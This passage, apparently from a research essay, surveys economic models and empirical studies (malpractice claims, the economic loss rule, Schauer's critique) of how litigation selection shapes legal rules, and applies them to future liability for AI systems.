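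Let p be the chance that the court rules for the efficient outcome, and D the two sides' joint saving in future costs if it does. If the opposite ruling would cost them the same amount, a trial is worthwhile only when:

(2p − 1)D > the two sides' trial costs

This example keeps D at $3 million for comparison, although Landes and Posner would expect any one ruling to matter less. The insurer's challenge with a 30% chance of success is now worth −0.4 × $3 million, a joint loss of $1.2 million, so the parties settle. With a 70% chance, it would be worth $1.2 million and they would go to trial. Litigation thus strengthens rules that are already fairly good, while people continue to organise their conduct around bad rules that nobody challenges in court.

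Landes and Posner doubted that dormancy would be so complete in practice, because it depends on the parties agreeing about p. Disagreement is probably the main cause of litigation, and old precedents become harder to interpret, which could revive a neglected area. They also expected contracts to limit the damage. A hospital buying an AI system, unlike a patient or bystander, can negotiate who pays for the system's errors, so a bad default rule only puts the hospital and the supplier to the trouble of writing a different one.

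They object that Priest assumed judges announce efficient rules at a constant rate, whatever earlier courts decided. If judges mostly follow precedent, frequent litigation of a bad rule usually confirms it. Their example scores the balance of precedents from 0 (wholly inefficient) to 1 (wholly efficient), with a starting average of 0.5. The inefficient half of the rules is litigated more, and its average falls from 0.25 to 0.125, while the average for the efficient half rises only from 0.75 to 0.80. The overall average drops to about 0.46, so more litigation of bad rules has made the law less efficient.

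### The long run with two rules

In 1980, Robert Cooter and Lewis Kornhauser asked where Rubin and Priest's process would end without help from judges. They used a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Miceli (2010), in *Judicial versus "Natural" Selection of Legal Rules*, reduces the model to two states, a good rule and a bad one.

Say that in each period litigants challenge the bad rule with probability 0.3 and the good rule with probability 0.1. A judge who hears a challenge replaces the rule half the time, with no idea which is better. The bad rule then has a 0.15 chance of falling in any period and the good rule a 0.05 chance. Let g be the long-run chance that the good rule is in force. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance:

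0.05g = 0.15(1 − g), so g = 0.75

The good rule is in force 75% of the time, or 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), even though judges decide by coin toss. But it never becomes permanent, so the law falls well short of converging on efficient rules. The good rule lasts 20 periods on average before a judge replaces it, and the bad rule then lasts between 6 and 7.

Miceli shows that respect for precedent affects how quickly this process moves but not where it ends. If judges replace a challenged rule 50% of the time, it takes about 5 periods, starting from the bad rule, for the good rule to become as likely as not. If they replace it only 5% of the time, that takes about 54 periods, though the long-run probability of the good rule is still 75%. That long-run probability may never matter for a technology that changes every few months.

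Judges' preferences can also outweigh the effect of litigants' choices about which rules to challenge. If litigants still challenged the bad rule three times as often as the good one, but judges replaced the good rule in 80% of challenges and the bad rule in only 20%, the good rule would be in force 43% of the time.

The 75% figure depends entirely on the bad rule attracting more challenges, and a rule can cause more injuries without doing so. In Miceli's model of accidents, defendants do not know how large each victim's loss is and make a single settlement offer. Victims with large losses reject it, and more of them do so when their chance of winning is higher. Take losses spread evenly between zero and $3 million, with combined trial costs of $0.6 million:

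| | Developers liable | Developers not liable |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries per period | 12 | 14 |
| Victim's chance of winning | 60% | 40% |
| Share of injuries that go to trial | 67% | 50% |
| Trials per period | 8 | 7 |

Some judges depart from the prevailing rule, so victims sometimes win even when it is against them. Freeing developers from liability causes two more injuries but one fewer trial, so litigants challenge the no-liability rule less often. If judges are unbiased on average, liability is the rule 47% of the time (7/15). Liability would still be the better rule if the extra care it induced cost developers less than $2.4 million, the value of two average injuries minus the cost of one more trial. Miceli nevertheless finds some tendency towards efficiency, because the cost of extra trials also counts against a rule.

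Diffuse failures are a more serious problem. If the bad rule injures people who never trace the harm to an AI system, litigants may challenge it with probability 0.05 instead of 0.3. The good rule would then be in force only a third of the time, assuming it is still challenged with probability 0.1. Rubin and Priest's mechanism depends on losses that people notice and can afford to sue over, which may be a small part of what a rule causes.

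### Learning from the cases a rule produces

The law professor Gillian Hadfield argued in 1992 that even judges who want efficient rules may not produce them, because they also need information and the existing rule affects what information reaches them. The rule changes how people behave, their behaviour determines which disputes arise, and judges learn from those disputes.

A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead a careful judge. Each of 100 AI developers could prevent $100,000 of expected harm by running a safety test. The test costs $40,000 each for 80 of them and $150,000 each for the other 20, whose systems are harder to test. Under the existing rule, any developer that skips the test is liable for the harm. The 80 run the test, and the other 20 skip it because paying for the injuries is cheaper.

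Every injury that reaches court now comes from a developer for whom the test cost more than the harm it would have prevented. A judge who applies the Hand formula correctly finds in each case that skipping the test was reasonable. If she concludes that developers in general need not run it, the 80 developers who had been testing stop too. Total costs then rise from $5.2 million ($3.2 million in testing and $2 million in harm) to $10 million in harm. Victims have little reason to sue because they expect to lose, so the judge and her successors may not see the evidence that would expose the mistake.

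In Rubin's and Priest's models, a good alternative to the existing rule is available, and a judge's chance of choosing it does not depend on which disputes she has seen. Selection therefore affects only how often she gets to choose. In Hadfield's model, the judge has to work out the alternative from the disputes in front of her, so selection also affects how well she chooses. More frequent litigation does not help if every new case comes from the same unrepresentative group.

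According to Rubin, her conclusion makes it impossible for judges to move towards efficiency, but the example supports a weaker claim. The judge could avoid the error by limiting the opinion to developers with unusually high testing costs, or by hearing evidence about companies outside the lawsuit. In *The T.J. Hooper*, for example, the court knew that another line had equipped its tugs with radios. But parties pay for evidence that helps them win, and a developer that skipped a test has no reason to show how cheaply its competitors ran it. The injured person would benefit from that information but may be unable to get it.

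### Judges who disagree with one another

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2005), in *The Evolution of Precedent*, return the focus to judges. The judges in their model have different biases, some towards victims and some towards defendants. Changing a precedent takes research, writing and persuasion, so a judge does it only if she dislikes the precedent enough to make the effort.

The model has two versions, depending on how judges change the law. In the first, they overrule precedents, replacing the old rule with one they prefer. Imagine three kinds of judge who would require AI developers to meet 10%, 50% or 90% of some demanding testing programme, where 50% is the efficient level. Each judge bothers to overrule a precedent only if it is more than 45 points from her own view. If the first ruling sets the standard at 50%, nobody changes it. If it sets the standard at 10%, a 50% judge leaves it alone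 because it is only 40 points from her view, but a 90% judge will eventually replace it. The law then swings between 10% and 90%, and the 50% judges never intervene.

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) analyse overruling and conclude that the conditions for the law to converge on efficient rules are "implausibly strict". The main exception is when moderate judges are willing to change precedents and heavily biased ones are not. Otherwise, polarised judges make the law unstable even if their average view is sensible.

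In the second version, judges distinguish, adding a fact to the earlier rule instead of discarding it. The 2005 paper illustrates this with dog bites. In its example, pit bulls are so dangerous that their owners should always be liable, while owners of golden retrievers should be liable only if nobody provoked the dog. The first case involves an unprovoked retriever, and a judge who dislikes dogs makes all owners liable. Later a retriever bites a man who kicked it. An efficiency-minded judge would excuse only the owners of provoked retrievers. A judge who sides with dogs would excuse the owners of all provoked dogs, including pit bulls, which may be worse than the original rule. If changing the law takes enough effort, only the judge who sides with dogs will do it.

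Distinguishing can still improve the law because it brings in facts that the first court left out. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, a dog's aggressiveness and the victim's quietness are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the owner should be liable when they add up to at least 1. The best rule based on aggressiveness alone sets the threshold at 0.5 and gives the wrong result in a quarter of disputes. Adding the best thresholds for quietness cuts that to an eighth. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that this gain makes legal change beneficial on average if changing the law is not too burdensome.

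Selection affects the law here through the order in which cases reach court. If the first AI disputes concern how a developer tested its system, courts will build the rule around testing. The rule will cover monitoring after release, or the user's own carelessness, only when a suitable dispute arises and a judge thinks the issue worth discussing. An efficiency-minded judge can choose the best rule for the facts before her and still leave later judges with a poor starting point.

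### Trends that no judge intends

Precedent can drift in one direction even if judges are unbiased. Historians have accused nineteenth-century American judges of favouring the railways. Hylton suggests that the railways may instead have benefited from the same process as doctors in malpractice law, in which careless defendants settle and careful ones win in court.

Hylton's 2005 model separates three reasons why the two sides may disagree enough to go to trial, each with a different effect on the law:

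- One side may know more about whether the defendant met the standard. Precedent then drifts towards the better-informed side in cases where it deserves to win.
- One side may know more about the judge's prejudices. Precedent then absorbs those prejudices, at least until the other side learns to expect them.
- The two sides may simply make different random errors, which push the law in no consistent direction.

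The first kind of drift is not necessarily harmful. A careful developer that wins at trial has explained to a court which precautions it took and why they were adequate, which nobody outside the company knew before. Hylton even expects this drift to restrain interest groups, because the better-informed side with the stronger case remains overrepresented when stakes are unequal, but he finds no clear trend towards efficiency.

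### Hard cases and chosen cases

Cindy Lee Garcia answered a casting call for an adventure film set in the Arabian desert. The film-makers dubbed insults to the prophet Muhammad over her lines, and she received death threats after the trailer appeared on YouTube. She sued to have the trailer removed, claiming copyright in her brief performance. Copyright law ordinarily gives minor actors no such right, because films would be unmanageable if it did, but a panel of federal appeal judges ruled for her in 2014. The full court reversed the decision the next year.

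*Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani 2021) uses the case to introduce a model of how sympathy can distort a rule. In the model, a court cares about both getting the right rule for future cases and reaching the right result in the present one. The law can take account of only one fact, measured from 0 to 1, and the best available rule draws the line at 0.5. Suppose a case at 0.6 also involves a hardship that the law cannot recognise. To reach the result it considers just, the court would have to move the line to 0.6. It does so if it cares more about that result than about distorting the rule by 0.1.

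Cases that matter more to the court are therefore more likely to make bad law. Close cases are too, because a small shift is enough to change the result, but the rules they produce are less bad for the same reason. A case with no hidden hardship does not damage the law, however famous it is, at least when a single court finds the facts and makes the rule.

The model also implies that strategic litigation can slightly improve the law even when the lawyer is pursuing her own aim. Shahshahani adds a lawyer who cares only about the eventual rule and can choose which case to bring. In a simplified version, cases fall at random between 0 and 1, and the court sets the rule wherever the case lies. Without the lawyer, the rule misses the ideal of 0.5 by 0.25 on average. If a lawyer who wants the rule at 0.8 can reject one case but must accept the next, she turns down anything below 0.46 because she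 expects another draw to land closer to 0.8. The average miss then falls to about 0.241, because the cases she rejects include those near 0, which are far from the ideal as well as from her own goal.

If the lawyer can reject as many cases as she likes, however, she can wait for one at almost exactly 0.8, her preferred rule, and the distance between the resulting rule and the ideal rises to 0.30. A little control over the choice of case helps even when the lawyer's views are extreme, but a lot of control does harm if her preferred rule is more than 0.25 from the ideal. A lawyer who wants 0.7 never does worse than chance, however many cases she can reject.

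An AI developer that can afford to settle every unwelcome case can reject far more than one. The model has only one person choosing cases, though, and plaintiffs' lawyers who want the opposite rule might resist a developer's choices by refusing to settle. The reassuring result about strategic litigation applies best where neither side can control for long which cases reach court.

Rules about who may sue can distort a whole field in the same way. Shahshahani gives the example of the American constitutional right against unreasonable searches, which courts have developed mainly in criminal trials. Enforcing the right there means excluding evidence against someone who may well be guilty, and he argues that judges' reluctance to do this has narrowed everyone's privacy. Courts first denied protection to suspects who had confided in undercover informants, and later applied the same reasoning to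 ordinary people's bank records. AI law could develop similarly, since negligence claims for purely financial harm face much higher barriers than claims for bodily injury. Courts would then decide what care requires in cases about physical injury, and might later apply the same standard to financial harm.

### Predictions for a technology with few precedents

The models differ most about the early years, when there are few rulings to follow and each new one matters more.

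| Model | Prediction for early AI law |
|---|---|
| Rubin (1977) | Little improvement until developers face opponents, such as insurers, who also expect many future cases |
| Priest (1977) | Improvement wherever bad rules cause large losses that victims can sue over |
| Landes and Posner | The first few rulings tip an even balance, and later ones entrench whichever side they favour |
| Cooter and Kornhauser (1980) | The starting rule may be bad and last for years, with the better rule gaining ground only through repeated challenges |
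| Hadfield (1992) | Early disputes are the most informative, because no rule has yet made developers' conduct uniform |
| Gennaioli and Shleifer | The first judge's views and the facts of the first case set the framework, and later judges add missing factors |
| Hylton | Unpredictable rulings while both sides are guessing, then a drift towards developers where they know more about their own care |
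| Shahshahani | A high risk of distortion if the first cases are tragic and prominent, or if one side can choose them freely |

In practice, the models differ on how to interpret a drop in litigation. If courts adopted a standard for some kind of AI failure and lawsuits then became rare, Rubin and Priest would have reason to think the standard was working. Landes and Posner's model allows another explanation, that injured people have stopped challenging a bad rule because they expect to lose. In Hadfield's account, the drop would also deprive judges of the cases they needed to find out which explanation was right. Counts of lawsuits alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers would also need evidence about injuries that never reached court and tests of how real doctrine has changed.

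## Studies of injuries, claims and trials in older fields

Medicine is the field where researchers can best count injuries that never reached a court, because hospitals keep a record on every patient, whether or not anyone complains. Doctors can read a random sample of the records, decide which patients were injured by careless treatment, and check which of them made a claim.

### The Harvard Medical Practice Study

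The best-known study of this kind began with a random sample of 31,429 patients discharged from 51 hospitals in New York State in 1984. Localio, Lawthers, Brennan and colleagues (1991) reported its findings on lawsuits in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, which the Congressional Record (1995) reprints in full as part of a Senate debate on liability reform.

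Nurses and records administrators screened the charts for 18 warning signs that treatment might have injured the patient. Two doctors then independently read each of the roughly 7,700 flagged charts. They judged whether treatment had caused an injury that prolonged the hospital stay or left a disability, and whether the care fell below what an average practitioner would have provided. If they disagreed, a third doctor decided. The reviewers found 280 negligent injuries, which corresponds to about 1% of hospital stays in the state.

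The researchers then looked for the same patients in the state's register of malpractice claims. They found 47 claims about the hospital stays in the sample, only 8 of them from the 280 patients with negligent injuries. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, Localio and colleagues estimated that 1.53% of negligent injuries led to a claim (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%).

The other 39 claims, or 83%, came from patients in whom the reviewers had found no negligent injury. Statewide totals do not show this mismatch. New York had an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, a ratio of 7.6 to 1, which could be misread as meaning that about 13% of the victims claimed. An earlier Californian study found a ratio of 10 to 1 but did not match claims to individual patients, so it could not show how many claims came from patients with negligent injuries.

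Some of the 39 claims may have had merit. Five alleged that a doctor had missed a diagnosis at an earlier outpatient visit, which a hospital chart might not show. In at least seven others, one of the two reviewers thought the care was negligent, and a single expert's opinion may be enough in court. The estimate of how few victims file claims is much more reliable. When the researchers counted every injury that either reviewer considered negligent, the share that led to a claim fell only from 1.53% to 1.51%.

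An estimated 5,400 patients a year suffered moderate to severe disability from clear negligence but made no claim, which is more than the total number of claims from all patients. Over half of these 5,400 patients were under 70, so many had probably lost wages.

### The same test in quieter states

California and New York were both unusually litigious, and the studies there took place during surges in malpractice suits. Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the research with 1992 hospital records. Doctors in Utah and Colorado faced about 7 claims per 100 doctors a year, half the New York rate.

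| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Records reviewed | 30,121 | 14,700 |
| Negligent injuries found | 280 | 161 |
| Claims about those hospital stays | 47 | 18 |
| Claims where reviewers found no negligent injury | 39 | 14 |
| Estimated share of negligent injuries leading to a claim | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The two percentages in the last row are based on 8 and 4 claims respectively, so neither is precise. But even at the top of the Utah and Colorado confidence interval, 4.9%, about 95% of negligent injuries would have led to no claim.

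Malpractice claims are a badly incomplete sample of negligence, but they contain a good deal of information about it. *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* disputes the common view that these results prove doctors are sued at random. It compares claims to a screening test for a rare disease, where most positive results are false even if the test is quite good. In the New York sample, before any weighting, 2.9% of patients with negligent injuries made a claim, against 0.13% of everyone else. Patients with negligent injuries were therefore about 22 times as likely to claim, and they made a minority of the claims only because they were less than 1% of the patients reviewed.

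### Who makes a claim

In Colorado, Studdert, Thomas and colleagues compared 109 patients who were injured by negligence but did not claim with 256 patients who claimed over treatment in the same year. The non-claimants' average age was 60, and the claimants' was 41. Minor disabilities made up 47% of the non-claimants' injuries but 18% of the claimants'.

These differences persisted after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income, insurance and severity of injury. The odds of not claiming were 6.3 times as high for a minor disability as for a major one, and 7 times as high for patients aged 75 or over as for those aged 18 to 44. The second figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 29.6. Patients on Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, were also less likely to claim than privately insured patients. Nobody knew how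 many of the 256 claimants had suffered negligence, which weakens the comparison.

The most likely explanation is that injury lawyers work for a share of the award. Lost earnings often make up much of it, so a lawyer can expect to earn less from a retired patient than from a 40-year-old with the same injury. The tilt towards severe injuries has some benefit, because it makes the claims more representative of failures weighted by harm. Favouring younger patients is harder to defend, because courts may seldom consider precautions that matter mainly to the very old, such as checking for interactions among many drugs.

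Outside medicine, the main evidence is a national survey of accident victims by the research organisation RAND. *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States* (Hensler, Marquis and colleagues, 1991) reported that only 19% of injured people considered a liability claim. Victims of motor accidents used the tort system more than other victims. They were more likely to be seriously hurt and more likely to blame someone else, which is easy when another driver is at the scene.

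The 19% is not comparable with the hospital figures. Many accidents are nobody's fault, so much of the remaining 81% had no claim to make. On the other hand, a survey can count only injuries people know about, whereas a doctor reading a chart can find negligence that the patient mistook for the course of the disease. The survey also left out some of the injuries hardest to trace. Hensler's *RAND Survey of Compensation for Accidental Injuries in the United States*, the archived data set, excludes harm from pharmaceutical products, work-related stress and fatal injuries.

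### Which claims go to trial

Researchers rarely learn much about settled cases, so few studies can compare them with tried ones, though malpractice insurers' files again make this possible. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues 2006), doctors reviewed a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and judged whether a medical error had caused the patient's injury. They found an error in 63% of the claims that involved an injury.

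Claims with an error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims without one. As a result, error claims made up 63% of all claims but only about 43% of trials. *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"* (Studdert and Mello, 2007) uses the same claims, and Klerman and Lee consider it perhaps the best test of whether tried cases differ from settled ones.

Trials therefore give a misleading picture of the care that led to the claims. Plaintiffs won 21% of the verdicts, but 61% of the claims that ended out of court brought a payment. Among claims that reached a verdict, plaintiffs won only 43% of those that involved errors, compared with 9% of the others. Studdert and Mello found that wrong results were more common in close cases, which should make up most trials under Priest and Klein's model.

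The reviewers could see how each claim had ended, which may have influenced their judgment of the care. An older New Jersey study, Taragin and colleagues (1992), largely avoids this problem. It used 8,231 closed cases from a doctor-owned insurer, which had assessed the care in each case soon after the claim arrived, usually by asking a doctor in the same specialty.

| Insurer's view of the care | Share of cases | Chance of reaching a jury verdict | Plaintiffs' win rate at verdict |
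|---|---|---|---|
| Defensible | 62% | 15% | 21% |
| Unclear | 13% | 10% | 30% |
| Indefensible | 25% | 5% | 42% |

Indefensible care accounted for a quarter of the cases but only a tenth of the verdicts. The insurer used its own assessments to decide when to offer a settlement, so the pattern partly reflects its policy. But Galanter expected repeat players to adopt such a policy and settle the cases they were likely to lose. The middle row fits the Priest-Klein model poorly, because under that model the unclear cases should have gone to trial most often. Models in which doctors know more than patients, or have more to lose, fit these figures better.

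*What We Know About Malpractice Settlements* argues that two decades of research show that weak claims fare worst, and that tort reformers and journalists have relied heavily on one contrary result. That result comes from a 1996 follow-up to the Harvard study, which concluded that the strength of a claim had no effect on whether it settled and called the whole process "an expensive sideshow". The larger sample that Studdert, Mello and colleagues assembled also suggests that merit matters. Among claims resolved out of court, 77% of those involving error brought a payment, compared with 34% of those without error.

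Klerman and Lee describe three tests from other fields, with conflicting results. In thirteenth-century England, crime victims could prosecute privately and settle with the accused. Judges later stopped respecting these settlements and took a jury's verdict anyway, which for a time the parties did not expect. Klerman (2012) could therefore compare verdicts in settled and litigated cases. According to Klerman and Lee, juries found defendants guilty in 82% of the litigated cases and 37% of the settled ones.

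Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) found almost no selection. They used confidential statements from New York City cases in which lawyers worked for a share of the winnings. The average trial award, multiplied by the chance of winning, nearly equaled the average settlement, and the two sets of amounts were distributed almost identically. Lederman (1999), by contrast, found that American tax disputes were more likely to go to trial when more money was at stake.

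### Why the results point in different directions

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies measured different things. Lederman's result concerns the size of the stakes and is what the Landes-Posner-Gould condition predicts. It doesn't show whether the taxpayers who went to trial had good cases.

The New York City study measured the value of claims, which combines damages with the chance of winning. Suppose the settled claims involve damages of $1 million and a 60% chance of winning, and the tried ones involve $3 million and a 20% chance. Both are worth $600,000 on average, so comparing their values would show no selection, even though the tried claims are much weaker and a court would see mostly careful defendants.

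Still, the New York City result is not merely an artefact of the method, because malpractice claims fail the same test. In the sample of 1,452 claims, plaintiffs won 21% of trials and received an average of $799,365 when they won, so the expected award at trial was about $168,000. The average out-of-court payment was much higher, at $462,099. Selection therefore seems to be stronger in some fields than in others.

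In studies that measure the merit of claims, whether tried claims are stronger or weaker than settled ones should depend on which side knows more and which has more to lose. Both factors should lead doctors to settle strong claims and fight weak ones, so the malpractice data cannot show which factor explains the pattern.

The thirteenth-century figures are harder to explain. A guilty defendant probably knew he was guilty, and fines went to the king, so he stood to lose more than his accuser could gain. On either theory, guilty defendants should have settled, leaving fewer of them among the litigated cases. The reported percentages show the opposite. But later in the same article, Klerman and Lee cite this study as an example of a low win rate for plaintiffs at trial. That conflicts with 82% of the litigated defendants being guilty, so one of the two descriptions must be mistaken. The 45-point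 gap is good evidence that settled and litigated cases differed greatly, but its direction is unreliable.

Settlement rates also vary between countries. About two-thirds of cases settle in the United States, but Klerman and Lee report that the rate elsewhere is often 20% or lower. It is below 25% in Taiwan, which has no broad discovery and where fewer litigants have lawyers. In *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, Chang and Hubbard (2018) analysed about half a million Taiwanese civil cases. They found that plaintiffs' win rates moved towards 50% in kinds of dispute where trials were rarer, as Priest and Klein predicted, and they rejected the rival prediction from models in which only one side has private information. This does not contradict the malpractice studies, because the Taiwanese data cover civil disputes in general, and in many of those neither side has an advantage in information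 like a doctor's.

In countries where few lawsuits settle, judges decide a larger share of the disputes that people file. Courts there may therefore base AI standards on a somewhat more representative mix of lawsuits than American courts do. Those lawsuits still leave out injured people who never sue.

### Most of the loss comes before anyone claims

Combining the American medical figures gives a rough estimate of how many cases drop out at each stage. Of 1,000 negligent injuries in New York hospitals, about 15 led to a claim. If 10% of those claims went to trial, as error claims did in the later study, one or two would end in a verdict. About 985 injuries would therefore never lead to a claim, and 13 or 14 claims would be settled or abandoned. The calculation mixes places and decades and treats medical error as negligence, but no plausible correction would make more cases drop out after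 a claim than before one.

The selection formula shows that losing cases makes a sample unrepresentative only when some kinds of case are lost more often than others. Claiming also seems to skew the sample more than selection for trial does. Patients with major disabilities were roughly six times as likely to claim as those with minor ones, after adjustment for their other characteristics. Claims without an error were then 2.3 times as likely to reach trial as claims with one.

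Patients with negligent injuries are about 22 times as likely as other patients to claim, but their claims are less than half as likely as other patients' claims to be tried. Settlement therefore weakens the link between negligence and trial, but these patients are still nine or ten times as likely as others to end up at trial.

This somewhat eases the worry that trials feature only blameless defendants, but it is less reassuring about how well claims represent all injuries. Economists have written far more about settlement than about whether injured people file claims, probably because court files are easier to obtain than hospital charts. The evidence from those charts suggests that the larger problem is the injured people who never sue.

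### How far medicine resembles AI

The hospital studies were possible because hospitals had recorded each patient's treatment before anyone thought of suing. AI developers may hold detailed logs of what their systems did, but outsiders cannot randomly sample them, and a log seldom shows what happened to the person afterwards. Public incident databases are the nearest substitute, but they depend mostly on what journalists notice.

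A patient who suspects a surgical mistake can also name the surgeon and usually ask for her chart. Someone whose loan application or medical summary passed through an AI system may not know that the system exists. If under 3% of negligent injuries lead to claims even when patients have this information, the rate for hidden AI failures could easily be lower. Victims of visible accidents are more likely to know what harmed them. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car is in much the same position as the motor accident victims in RAND's survey, and has an obvious company to blame.

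Reviewers in an equivalent study of AI failures would also have much less settled practice to judge against than doctors had. Doctors could ask what a competent colleague would have done, and even they often disagreed. Studdert, Mello and colleagues had second reviewers check a tenth of the files and measured agreement with the kappa statistic, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.63 for whether an error had occurred, and only 0.42 in cases about missed diagnoses.

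The economics of claiming should apply more directly to AI. Lawyers will prefer AI cases with severe injuries and large lost earnings, as they do in medicine. Developers, like doctors, have reason to settle strong claims and take weak ones to trial. They may do so more consistently, because a developer that controls its own defence has no insured doctor who can block a settlement. Doctors in the New Jersey study had that power, and some indefensible cases may have reached juries because of it.

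People injured by AI could find it easier to bring small claims than patients injured by surgeons. A surgeon's mistake normally harms one patient, so a lawyer has to recover the whole cost of investigating it from that patient's award. A flaw in a widely used AI system may harm thousands of people in the same way. Once one of them has traced the cause, a law firm can use the same experts and documents for the others, which makes even modest losses worth pursuing.

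## Studies of how cases shape rules and judges

Malpractice research can show that tried cases differ from the rest, but not whether the difference makes the law worse. A direct test would compare the rules courts made with the rules they would have made from a representative set of disputes, but nobody can observe those hypothetical rules. Researchers have instead followed one rule through many decisions to see whether it improved, or studied how judges use the case in front of them to make a rule for others.

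### One rule in 461 decisions

The economic loss rule bars tort claims for purely financial losses. If a builder fits windows badly and rain comes in, the owner cannot sue in tort for the cost of refitting them, though she may have a claim under her contract. If the water ruins her furniture, she can sue in tort. A customer defrauded by an AI sales agent faces a similar limit.

In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) collected all 461 American state appellate decisions they could find from 1970 to 2005 on the rule in construction disputes. In all but 11, the plaintiff had a contract with the defendant or could have had one. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer thought it was probably efficient to hold such parties to their contracts, because people who can bargain over a risk usually know their business better than a judge does. Posner had given the same reason in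 1990, when he applied the rule as a federal judge.

They read each opinion and recorded the main exception the court made, if any. They called an exception idiosyncratic if other courts had rejected it. For each decision that relied on such an exception, they could point to a similar dispute in which a court had applied the rule.

| What the court did | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the rule | 290 | 63% |
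| Made an exception most states accept, such as fraud or damage to other property | 114 | 25% |
| Made an idiosyncratic exception, such as a builder's duty to a homeowner | 57 | 12% |

Both widely accepted and idiosyncratic exceptions became rarer in the 1970s and 1980s, and idiosyncratic ones fell to about 10% of decisions by the mid-1990s. Then they became more common again. This fits neither of the patterns we would expect if the law moves towards efficiency. All exceptions should fade over time if the efficient rule has none, and only the idiosyncratic ones should fade if it includes the widely accepted exceptions. Niblett and his co-authors remark that if they had written ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged.

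The evidence for the late rise is not very strong. For idiosyncratic exceptions, the rise has a t-statistic of 1.83, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The t-statistic reaches 2.01 if the count includes decisions in which the court accepted such an exception but found that the plaintiff's facts did not fit it. The data stop in 2005, so the rise could be a lasting reversal or a temporary one.

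The differences between states are harder to dismiss. Courts in Colorado consistently held that builders owe property owners a duty in tort, while courts in neighbouring Utah held that they do not. Virginia rejected the duty, and West Virginia and Maryland accepted it in some circumstances. Florida's courts refused to impose a similar duty on architects until the state's supreme court imposed one in 1999. Construction differs little between neighbouring states and changed little over the period, so it is difficult to argue that each state had found the rule that suited it. Each decision may have been right on facts that the coding missed. Niblett and colleagues concede that they cannot test this, but they found that at least one judge dissented in 19% of the decisions that relied on an idiosyncratic exception, compared with 9% of those that relied on an accepted one.

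These results count against the strong version of Rubin and Priest's argument, in which litigation permanently eliminates bad rules. They fit Cooter and Kornhauser's model better, in which the better rule is in force most of the time but never becomes permanent. In this sample, 88% of decisions applied either the rule or a widely accepted exception to it. The definition of efficiency is disputable because it is largely Posner's, but the contradictions between states do not depend on it.

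Niblett and colleagues argue that the choice of disputes for appeal cannot explain their result, because they read the rule in each opinion instead of inferring it from how often plaintiffs won. This is a good answer to the problem Priest and Klein raised about win rates, but it does not show that judges would have written the same rules if they had seen other disputes. The study contains some evidence that they would not have. Changes in the claims plaintiffs chose to bring explain part of the late rise in exceptions, and the relative economic power of the two sides also influenced the law. Niblett and colleagues also discuss a theory that plaintiffs sue where they expect sympathetic judges, which would make the states' rules diverge.

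Very little other evidence of this kind exists. More than thirty years after Posner proposed that commercial law converges on efficiency, Niblett and colleagues described the idea as empirically untested. One rule in one industry cannot settle the question, but its history suggests that AI developers should not expect courts to agree quickly. State appeal courts decided about 13 of these cases a year, on a technology that hardly changed, and still disagreed after 36 years.

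### From one dispute to a general rule

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1870 that the common law has the merit of deciding the case first and the principle afterwards. On this view, a judge can see from a real dispute how a rule will affect people. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that a real dispute is more likely to mislead the judge than to help her.

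His argument starts from what a rule is. A judge who gives a reason for her decision commits later courts to it, at least to some extent, so she is also deciding a large number of future disputes. To do that well she has to estimate what those disputes will be like. She has one of them in front of her, in great detail, and has to imagine the others. Schauer draws on three findings from psychology to predict how her estimate will go wrong:

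- **Availability.** People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Someone buying insurance a week after a hurricane will overestimate the chance of another. The judge will likewise tend to assume that most future disputes resemble the one she has just heard.
- **Anchoring.** People start from the first value they meet and adjust too little. Warning them about it does not help much, so a judge who knows that her case is unusual may still imagine the others as too similar to it.
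- **Issue framing.** People weigh the considerations that someone has drawn to their attention. If the first dispute over an AI system turns on whether the developer tested it, the judge will think of later disputes as being about testing, even where monitoring or the user's conduct matters more.

Having to decide who wins adds to the problem. The judge wants the right result for the people in court, and the rule that produces it most directly may work badly for everyone else. Schauer compares her to a pilot who is so busy with the controls that he fails to see another aircraft. Shahshahani's model of sympathetic plaintiffs starts from the same pressure, but its judge knows that she is bending the rule, while Schauer's judge believes that she has chosen a good one.

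One of Schauer's examples is *Kumho Tire Co v. Carmichael* (1999), in which the Supreme Court had to decide how strictly trial judges should screen expert witnesses who rely on technical experience. The expert in that case blamed a tyre's failure on a defect in its design or manufacture, although its owners had driven it until it was bald and repaired it badly several times. Schauer argues that the Court wrote a rule suited to bogus experts without any serious data on how common such experts are. People injured by AI systems will nearly always need experts, who will have to satisfy that rule.

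Another example is *New York Times Co v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court's first real libel case under the First Amendment. An Alabama official was using a libel suit against supporters of the civil rights movement, and the Court made it extremely hard for public officials to win such suits. No other country adopted the same rule in the next forty years. Schauer argues that the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule if somebody had asked them for one on libel, though he does not say that the rule they wrote is wrong. He admits that his own examples may be unrepresentative, and offers them to show that the distortion can happen, not how often it does.

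### How much of the skew reaches the rule

Schauer's mechanism can operate even without a skewed sample, because a judge who sees one randomly chosen dispute can still mistake an outlier for a typical case. A skewed sample pushes these mistakes in one direction, as a simple calculation can show.

Suppose that a judge, in estimating some feature of future disputes, gives weight w to the case before her and weight 1 − w to accurate background knowledge. Averaged over many judges and cases, the error in the estimate is:

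average error = w × (sample mean − population mean)

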